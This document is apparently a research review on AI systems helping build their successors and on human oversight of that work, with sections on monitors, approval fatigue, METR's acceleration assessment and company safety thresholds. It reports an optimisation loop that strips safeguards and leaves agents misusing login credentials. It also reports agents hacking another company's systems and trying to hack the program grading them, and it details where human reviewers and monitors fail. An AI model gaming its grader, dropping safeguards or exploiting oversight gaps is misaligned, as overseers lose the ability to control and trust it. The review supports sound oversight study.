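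The significance rule failed when a safeguard made the agent less successful at its ordinary work, because deleting the safeguard then brought a real gain. Larger batches, which usually improve a test, made this worse because they let the gate detect smaller gains and so accept the deletion of safeguards that lowered task success by less. When one safeguard lowered task success by 15 percentage points, all six agents kept their protection with batches of 20 tasks and lost it with batches of 40.

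The loss of a safeguard can remain harmless until something else changes. One finished scaffold misused login details in 2.5% of runs with the model used during the loop, at most 5% with two stronger models, and 57.5% with a weaker model that relied on different safeguards. The danger depends on whether an operator reuses the scaffold with another model, or comes to need the missing safeguard for some other reason, without checking again.

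One of the two remedies that So and colleagues tested puts the safety text where the system cannot edit it. This protects only text that designers recognise as relevant to safety. In three runs with GEPA, a method that rewrites an agent's instructions, every safety rule survived word for word, but changes elsewhere led two of the final scaffolds to misuse login details when run with the weaker model.

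The other remedy accepts a change only if the agent would remain safe after losing any one of its remaining safeguards. No agent lost protection under this rule, but in the clean-up setting the rule lowered task success by 35 points because it kept safeguards that hindered the task.

The evidence comes from two small environments, and 49 of the 177 predictions that So and colleagues registered in advance failed. It is good evidence that a low rate of observed harm can hide a loss of protection, but not good evidence of how often this happens in practice.

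### What people miss when they approve actions

Moser and colleagues' theorems apply only to fully automatic procedures, so they do not cover a gate that consults a person, but they do not show that people do any better either. Scrivens's argument would also apply to a reviewer who judged changes by the same overlapping features as a classifier. The reliability of human reviewers has to be measured, and most of the evidence concerns programmers working with coding agents, not researchers approving a self-improving system.

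Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. To find out what people miss, the company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

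An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the 116 it missed, so requiring both to approve each command would have blocked only 89.6%. Anthropic was defending a decision to make the classifier the default. The testers also had no projects to protect. People guarding their own work might do better, but that would not explain why the testers refused less often as the requests accumulated.

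Such error rates matter over a long series of changes. Suppose one proposed change in 1,000 is harmful. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful changes has about a 58% chance of accepting at least one harmful change over 1,000 proposals. For a classifier that catches 89%, the chance is about 10%.

People outside the software industry also often approve actions they did not ask for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 such people supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. Those who decided on every action separately spent about eight seconds on each and approved 40% of the seven. One of the seven was a phone call to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. Excluding that call, they approved 32%.

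In a second group, a model handled routine actions and referred the rest to the participant. It referred all seven of the extra actions, and participants approved 46% of them. A third group wrote their own rules in advance but mostly chose to have the assistant ask, and then approved 67% of the extra actions it asked about. All three groups reported feeling in control.

### What people miss when they review code

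A finished piece of code gives a reviewer more to inspect than a request to run a command, but the reviewer can still miss defects. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed 36 people working with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. The participants readily noticed faults that caused a visible failure, but often missed defects that passed the automatic checks, while feeling highly confident. This is a serious weakness in any process where a person reviews only what has already passed a test, because every defect that reaches the reviewer is the kind people tend to miss.

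Reviewers may spend longer on code without reviewing it better. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) describes an eye-tracking experiment with 32 practitioners in which some human-written code was labelled as AI-generated. Participants looked at the labelled code for up to 60% longer when it was complex, but they did not scan it more thoroughly. The experiment did not measure how many faults they found.

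Some code is accepted without any review. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) examined pull requests, which are proposals to change a shared software project. Among accepted pull requests that people had written with AI, 79% had received no outside review or comment, compared with about 20% of those written without AI. Easier tasks may explain part of the gap. Pull requests that AI agents submitted on their own nearly always drew a human response, so projects may be relying on people who submit AI-assisted code to check it themselves.

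Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 AI-generated pull requests. But in projects that received both AI-generated and human-written pull requests, people took part in reviewing similar shares of each, about 30% and 31%. The content of the reviews differed more, with about 26% of human comments on AI-generated code being instructions to an AI agent, compared with 2% for human-written code.

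### Volume and time pressure

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce, a problem Anthropic also expects in its own development work. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review. Frequent approval without close review was more common among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among the others (43%). The answers are self-reported and the sample is not representative, but people have little reason to exaggerate their own carelessness.

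Other studies suggest why attention falls. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), developers said that how closely they checked an agent's work depended on time pressure, their trust in the agent and the importance of the task. People interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said they checked less after an agent had succeeded several times. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports programmers' complaints that a heavier load made them less motivated to review and that polished AI code was harder to judge.

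Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for the tendency to stop paying close attention after many requests. Some people give up reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 they had approved a request that did not make its effects clear. These reports cannot show how often approval fails, but they show that asking more often can lead people to stop answering.

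### When a person's approval still means something

An automatic test compares each change with a standard somebody has already chosen, while a human reviewer can ask whether that standard is still right. Lenat did this with the Eurisko rule that took credit for other rules' discoveries, even though the program's own measure showed nothing wrong.

Developers seem to use their judgment mostly in this way. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% said they stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% because it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% mentioned risky or destructive commands. Anthropic likewise found that users reject 39% of the plans its agent presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. These rejections show that people engage with a proposal when they can see its purpose, but many are probably matters of preference,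 so they don't show that people are good at spotting danger in a plan.

This favours having people approve changes to a self-improving system's goal, evaluator or scope, and leaving most routine changes to automatic checks. Reviewers would make fewer decisions, each about something a test cannot settle. The automatic checks would need to be good, since people would no longer review most changes.

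A reviewer who refuses harmful and ordinary requests at nearly the same rate provides almost no protection. Late in a session, Anthropic's testers refused about 5% of dangerous commands, while its users ordinarily refuse about 3% of all requests, though the comparison is rough because the two groups differ. A company can test its reviewers by occasionally showing them a harmful change that will never take effect and counting how many reject it.

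## Anthropic's use of Claude to build Claude

Claude is the best-documented case of an AI system helping to build its own successor. Anthropic's engineers and researchers use each version to write code and run experiments for the next. In June 2026, Anthropic published internal data on how much of this work Claude does and how well. After 11 weeks of access to the company's data, METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Claude's help was probably speeding up progress.

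### How much code Claude writes

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released an early version of its coding agent, Claude Code. If anything, 80% understates Claude's share, because Anthropic's records miss some of Claude's code and the rest includes code that ordinary programs generated.

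Engineers are also merging much more code. The number of lines each engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and in the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the 2024 level. Anthropic warns that this "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines ignores their quality.

Kwa (2026) started from this figure to estimate a more than twofold gain for researchers, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his model. If coding is half of a researcher's work and every finding needs both halves in fixed proportions, Amdahl's law allows at most twice as many findings, which would need only twice as much code. So if the amount of code has risen eightfold, either these assumptions are wrong or much of the new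 code adds little. One person who replied to Kwa described the second possibility, saying that they could now test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but no company would have paid someone to spend four years on them, so the estimate overstates the time Claude saved.

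Anthropic also reports that Claude's code is getting better. As judged by another copy of Claude, it succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended programming tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Staff opinions vary, but many think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good.

### Tests of research ability

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model a program that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the program as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of checks. Claude rewrites the program, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

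Anthropic cautions that the size of the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting program leaves, so this result is no reason to expect a 52-fold gain in real training. When AlphaEvolve improved a program that Google used to train Gemini, total training time fell by 1%. The comparisons with older models and people are more informative because the task was the same for all of them. Claude now outperforms skilled people at this kind of work, where someone else sets the goal and a computer can score every attempt.

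A second experiment, published in April 2026, gave Claude more freedom. Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety that matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than they are. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared their findings and tried again.

The score was the share of the gap a method closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If those were 60% and 80%, for example, a method that brought the strong model to 70% would have closed half the gap. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the actual gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power.

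The agents designed every experiment themselves, which goes well beyond speeding up a given program. But they worked far more hours than two people can in a week, and the comparison does not show how the researchers would have done with ten times as long. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, so the agents always knew whether they were making progress. The method closed almost the whole gap in a small test but worked less well on models of the size that Anthropic sells, so part of its score may have come from details of the test.

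#### Choosing the next step

Most research has no such score, and a researcher has to keep deciding what to try next. To test how well Claude makes such decisions, Anthropic looked through sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing. It picked 129 moments at which the researcher took an unhelpful direction. Various Claude models saw only the work up to each moment and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

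Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. The comparisons favour the models because they include only human choices that had gone badly. The judge also knew how each human choice had turned out, but nobody had tried the models' proposals and found their problems.

Anthropic therefore ran the same test on 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, and the models' proposals beat the researcher's choice only about 20% of the time. If good and bad choices were equally common, a model with scores of 64% and 20% would make the better proposal in about 42% of cases. That would make it useful as an adviser but a poor replacement for the researcher. Researchers also don't know at the time whether their own choice is a good one, so they have no simple rule for when to follow Claude's suggestion. The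 rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either figure alone, because it compares models on the same moments.

### Where people still decide

Anthropic says people still set the goals but often no longer need to specify the method. They decide which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Engineers also direct and review the code that Claude writes. According to the company, carrying out the work now takes almost no human time, although it still takes computing power.

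Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. An engineer who spent an hour a day reviewing code in 2024 would need eight hours to give the same attention to eight times as much code. Outside engineering, employees working with Claude also produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

Part of the company's answer is an automated reviewer, a copy of Claude that checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can be merged. When Anthropic ran the reviewer on old code, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website. That is a real gain, since human engineers had missed all of these bugs, but about two thirds would still have got through. People had written that code, and Claude may be worse at finding its own mistakes, since agents built on models from the same family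 tend to fail on the same tasks.

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its model research and development. According to the Los Angeles Times, this means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that the share had been below 1% in February, and that Claude at least collaborates in more than 90% of the work. The categories come from an Epoch AI scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude had not reached full autonomy in any of the areas measured. Full autonomy would mean finding a problem, solving it and putting the solution into use without a person.

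Anthropic based the 26% figure on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports the company's warnings that there is no standard method for measuring this and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. The rise since February is too large to dismiss as a measurement error. But the figure only describes how much of the work Claude leads, and the research that people still lead may matter more for the next model than its share suggests.

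Supervision at this scale is mostly automatic. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. A monitoring system checks each action before the agent takes it, and that month it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system examines the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review. People see about 50 of those. A person can therefore give an agent a task and judge the result without seeing most of what the agent did in between.

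### METR's assessment

METR had already criticised Anthropic's evidence on automated research. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, and found that the report did not establish it. The report relied on a staff survey with too few people and poorly framed questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument dealt with full automation and overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research before then.

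The assessment of November 5 addressed that possibility. METR's staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. They examined benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, data on algorithmic efficiency, and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 employees. KSL reported that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies have given it access to their models and credits to use them.

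METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking everything into account, METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

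METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives a tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. If the 80% estimate is right, the company's progress would now be about 1.2 times its old speed without AI, instead of 1.9 times. AI would therefore be making progress roughly 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

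That is far below what employees report. The Indian Express reported that in informal Slack polls, those using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure from a few months earlier. METR considered these answers very weak evidence. People put little effort into them, and someone who finishes their own tasks 12 times faster does not make the whole company 12 times faster.

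Most of the acceleration came from people using Claude as an assistant. METR understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described early signs of such contributions. METR found no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or new algorithms would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

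#### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether its conclusions depended on it. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing them would show other companies how to go faster, increasing the risks that concern METR. This argument is reasonable for particular techniques but less convincing for aggregate figures, such as forecasts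 of how future models will score, which outsiders need to judge how fast progress may become.

In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version. The public statement was true, but readers could not tell from it how close the figure was to 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

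McCandlish promised that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed of progress. On November 10 the company stated in a filing for its share offering that, based on what it expected from future models, it had met the threshold. It did not identify those models in the filing or say how much acceleration it expected from them, but it promised further reports. Two days later, Zinner looked for a separate announcement and found none.

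### Doubts about the doubling

Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. METR suggested this might be because Anthropic was catching up with its rivals or because its models were less closely tuned to the tests. If Anthropic was catching up, some of its acceleration would disappear once it drew level.

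In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes how the philosopher Toby Ord also arrived at 1.4, by a different route. The Mythos models came from a much larger training run than their predecessors, and a larger run usually brings a one-time jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, scores rise only about 1.4 times as fast as before. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic had redacted, not on the benchmark scores. METR reported that the redacted evidence made it take the twofold figure more seriously.

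Shlegeris is right about METR's reasoning, but in his reply he asks the public to accept evidence it can't see. Some checking is possible with public data. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried it expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced. Still, anyone relying only on what Anthropic allowed METR to publish should probably treat 1.4 as a serious possibility alongside 1.9. The case for some acceleration is considerably stronger than for any particular number.

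Another problem is that the index measures tasks with answers that are easy to check. Companies train their models heavily on such tasks, so scores may have risen faster than the models' usefulness in research. METR listed this among the reasons why its estimate might be too high, but it also gave reasons why the estimate might be too low. For example, AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks have not accelerated much, even though AI has begun to solve some of the field's most famous open problems. Nobody yet has a good measure of progress on less clearly defined work.

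### OpenAI's account of its own research

OpenAI published a comparable account, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, in September 2026. Willison (2026) reproduces its chart of the daily cost of AI use by the company's median researcher. The cost was close to zero in February, about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. At the August rate, a researcher's AI use would cost $150,000 over a year of 250 working days. Willison guesses that the steep rise in late July began when employees got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

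These figures measure research inputs. A company might spend four times as much because the agents have become four times as useful, or because a new model costs more to run and employees leave more copies of it working. Anthropic's data on code, experiments and benchmark scores come closer to measuring results, and an outside group has examined some of them. OpenAI's chart suggests that Anthropic is not unusual, since researchers at both companies came to rely heavily on agents during the same months.

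The companies describe the next stage in similar ways. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and hopes that such a system could also do safety research. But the Los Angeles Times quotes its admission that it does not know how to "safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement). Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that OpenAI had also paused some training after finding that its models had hacked into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, so people were then doing more than choosing the direction of the research.

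### Commercial interest

Anthropic has a financial stake in how people see these results. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that the June report appeared while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. The report presents self-improvement mainly as a danger that might justify a pause, but in a November video for investors, which Willison transcribed, the company presented it as a competitive advantage. Co-founder Tom Brown explained that Anthropic looks for "compute multipliers", or gains in algorithmic efficiency. He expected Claude to eventually discover them entirely by itself, and said he expected the company would then find them faster and faster.

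According to the same video, adapting Anthropic's software to a new make of chip used to take dozens of engineers several months, but Mythos got Claude running on AMD's chips in three days with almost no human help. Investors cannot check how much preparation or later repair the three-day figure leaves out.

A company with shares to sell has a reason to exaggerate how much AI accelerates its work. METR's findings partly address this concern, because METR had access to the underlying data and concluded that Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration. But Anthropic may have a different incentive in a safety report, since admitting to faster progress could commit it to expensive precautions. Readers therefore have reason to distrust both its high and its low figures, and the redactions leave them few ways to check either.

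### What the "self" is

The writer and researcher Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. Every automated loop replaces human judgement with some signal, such as a test result, and something has to produce that signal and change it when it stops being useful. He doubts that a present-day model can do this for every part of its own development. He thinks having many agents work together does not solve the problem, because they are copies with the same training and tend to converge on the same ideas. He compares such a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker.

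Salvaggio supports this with an experiment on open-ended research. Models were given the research questions from papers submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference but not yet published. They had to design a study, carry it out and evaluate the results, and the papers' human authors graded their work. The models managed the engineering but failed at the rest. They were poor at deciding what evidence would settle a question, and they persisted with approaches that had plainly not worked.

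Salvaggio's evidence seems to conflict with the supervision experiment, in which Claude's agents did far better than two researchers. The results probably differ because the agents in that experiment got a score after every attempt, showing how much of the gap they had closed, while the agents Salvaggio describes had to decide for themselves what would count as progress. His evidence is therefore a strong objection to the idea that Claude could already run Anthropic's research alone, but neither Anthropic nor METR claims that it could.

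Salvaggio's argument about closed loops is a weaker objection to the acceleration that METR reported. At Anthropic, the system that improves is the company, in which people supply the questions and notice dead ends while Claude does much of the remaining work. The loop is also not closed, because experiments on real models bring in information that Claude did not already have. Anthropic adds that most AI progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and rarely from sudden insights, and that Claude is good at this kind of work. If so, the process can speed up a great deal before Claude learns to choose good questions, although the people who choose them remain part of the "self" that improves.

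### Which of Good's premises the process meets

Good's argument starts with a machine that is better than any person at designing intelligent machines. Claude is better than any person at some parts of this work, such as making a training program faster, but not at others, such as choosing what to investigate. In an assessment published in November 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to being able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers. The argument next requires the machine to design a better successor. Claude can't do this by itself, but Anthropic and Claude have done it together repeatedly.

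The important premise for this combined system is the one Good left unstated, that each gain in ability brings a large enough gain in the ability to make further gains. METR's result is the best evidence so far that better models speed up work on their successors, but it does not show that the gains will stay as large. A one-time doubling from one steady speed to another would also produce the 1.9 figure. Anthropic's computing power was also growing during the measured year, so the data cannot show whether the acceleration is self-sustaining.

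The intelligence-explosion argument assumes that each generation able to build a better successor will do so. This has held so far because people keep choosing to build the next model. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. The company finished training one new internal model around that time and another between September and October.

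Human direction does slow this process in places, because people have to review code and find time to pursue good ideas. We can estimate the total delay very roughly by supposing that AI makes the work it helps with 12 times faster, as employees claim, and the company's overall progress 1.6 times faster. By Amdahl's law, almost 60% of the research cycle would then be as slow as before. But that share overstates the delay from human direction, because it includes waiting for training runs and experiments, which would take just as long with nobody in charge. The 12 is also probably much too high, and a lower figure would make the share smaller.

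People make most of the decisions about which work is worth doing and whether the result is good, but none of these decisions limits how much more capable the next model may be. When a researcher has chosen well, Claude's alternative is better only about a fifth of the time, so replacing researchers with Claude today would probably slow progress. If Claude became the better judge of what to try, waiting for a person would slow the work without improving the choice, and people would stay involved only if somebody insisted on it.

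## Rules that require human approval or a slowdown

In March 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing as the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and agreed on a list of "red lines" for AI. The first in its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is that no system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". AI companies have since set their own thresholds for automated research, and Anthropic has proposed slowing such research by law. Neither the thresholds nor the proposal would require a person to approve each improvement.

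### What the Beijing red line forbids

The statement partly explains "improve" by saying that the rule covers exact copies and new systems "of similar or greater abilities". The rule would therefore allow OpenAI's use of GPT-5.6 Sol to train the smaller Luna, but it would not allow a Claude model to build the next Claude without people. It is less clear whether the rule covers changes to a scaffold. If it does, the Darwin Gödel Machine broke the rule in 2025 by rewriting its own code without anyone having to approve the changes. The scientists were probably not worried about a coding agent in a sandbox, so a regulator would have to decide how capable a system must be before the rule applies.

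"Approval" could refer to a single change or a whole project. The researchers who started the Darwin Gödel Machine approved the run, and somebody at Anthropic approves each large training run, even if Claude has made thousands of changes to the code behind it. If approving the whole project is enough, almost every developer complies. If every change needs approval, a company with 30,000 agents working at once would have to give up most of them to comply. A workable rule would probably require approval for a few important steps, such as starting a large training run or first using a new model for research.

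"Assistance" is the hardest word to apply. Approval lets people stop the process, whereas assistance makes the process depend on their work. Anthropic's engineers clearly assist Claude when they set its goals and review its code, but a company that only supplied chips and electricity would also be assisting in a sense. Read literally, the rule also forbids any model able to build its successor alone, even if the model always asked for permission first. Developers could comply by limiting the model's abilities or withholding the computers and access it would need.

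In its nonbinding Beijing statement, IDAIS called for developers to prove that their systems would not cross the red lines, and for governments to register the largest models and training runs. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* later proposed that developers present this proof to their national authorities.

### What the companies' thresholds trigger

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will respond as its models become more dangerous. The current version, 3.3, dates from May 2026. Zinner describes two ways to meet its threshold for automated research. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two years would have brought before. The second has several conditions:

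- The pace must be double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and double the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help.
- Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase.
- The trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

Anthropic meets the threshold if it either observes or expects such a doubling. In its policy updates (2026), the company clarified that it means doubled progress in AI capabilities, not doubled researcher productivity. The difference is large, since employees already report being 12 times as productive.

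GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, on reaching this threshold, Anthropic commits to pursue the relevant goals in a published safety roadmap. According to Zinner, the plans include recording all critical AI development work and using AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. Anthropic also plans security research and systematic tests of whether its models have the intended goals. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not commit to following them on its own. These commitments would make the process easier to monitor, but they do not require Anthropic to slow down or a person to approve each change.

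Earlier versions were stricter. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that until February 2026 Anthropic had promised to stop training a model that reached certain thresholds unless it could be sure the model was safe. An executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic says it can still pause whenever it thinks it should.

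Anthropic decides for itself whether it has met the threshold. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, has been able to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, and the reviewers have needed its approval.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a later trigger and a stronger response than Anthropic's policy. A model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement if, compared with 2024, it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI must then tighten its security. The "Critical" level is either a superhuman research agent or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. At that level, OpenAI would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The company's leadership makes these decisions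 with advice from an internal group. A company that doubled its pace of progress could meet Anthropic's threshold but still be far from the level at which OpenAI promised to halt development.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 also has two levels. A model reaches one if it substantially accelerates AI progress, and the other if it can do, at a similar cost, all the work of any Google team that improves AI. Google DeepMind recommends stronger security at both levels. It reviews the case for a model's safety both before release and before large-scale use inside the company. The review before internal use matters here because a model can speed up research on its successor without being released.

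### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its threshold by mid-July 2026, though Zinner notes that most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking it had not. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, said after reading her colleagues' November report that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

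Anthropic's position changed within about two weeks, as Zinner shows by comparing three versions of the prospectus for its share offering. On October 26 the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had already happened. On November 10 it stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The day before, it had published an assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 saying it did not think the model met the threshold, though it called this judgement uncertain.

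The two November statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's overall pace. Allowing for expectations also makes sense, because the research behind a faster trend is finished before the trend shows up in test scores. But outsiders can check a forecast only if they know what it predicts, and Anthropic removed its forecasts from METR's public report.

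The dispute matters less than it would have under the old policy, because crossing the threshold no longer requires Anthropic to stop. It mainly affects how soon the company must have its monitoring and security plans in place.

### From a pause to "pacing"

In June 2026 Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI. Scientific American reports that the company loosely modelled the idea on treaties limiting intermediate-range nuclear missiles. All the leading laboratories would have to take part, and each would have to show credibly that it had slowed down. Anthropic gave few details. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he did not think it was a genuine call to slow down. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) points out that a pause would suit a company already earning billions of dollars,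 since its revenue would continue.

Three months later, Anthropic's chief executive made a more definite proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

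He said he had not supported earlier calls for a pause because researchers could have learned little about controlling stronger models from those of 2023, which were too weak to act coherently in the world. He thought an extra year or two would be far more useful now, because current models show many of the faults that researchers need to study.

His plan had three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, much as some banks have government supervisors working inside them. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately.

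Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the call and promised to admit evaluators too, according to Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* (2026). Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Neither man endorsed the whole plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* (2026) notes. The Indian Express also lists Google DeepMind among the supporters, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump among the opponents. The US and Chinese governments would have to enforce the plan, but neither supported it. Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026), reports Trump's reason as "whoever wins AI wins", and China's leader, Xi Jinping, dismissed the plan as a "Cold War playbook".

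The first step has gone further than the other two. By November, Anthropic had begun working with evaluators inside the company, and a White House accord had recommended similar arrangements across the industry. But Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) argues that the laboratories are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, because they also want to protect their trade secrets.

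### The 14-day wait

On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed laws on risk assessment, testing, outside evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and the overall pace of AI progress. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) adds that the government could block models it considered unsafe, and that companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

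The speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait may become longer.

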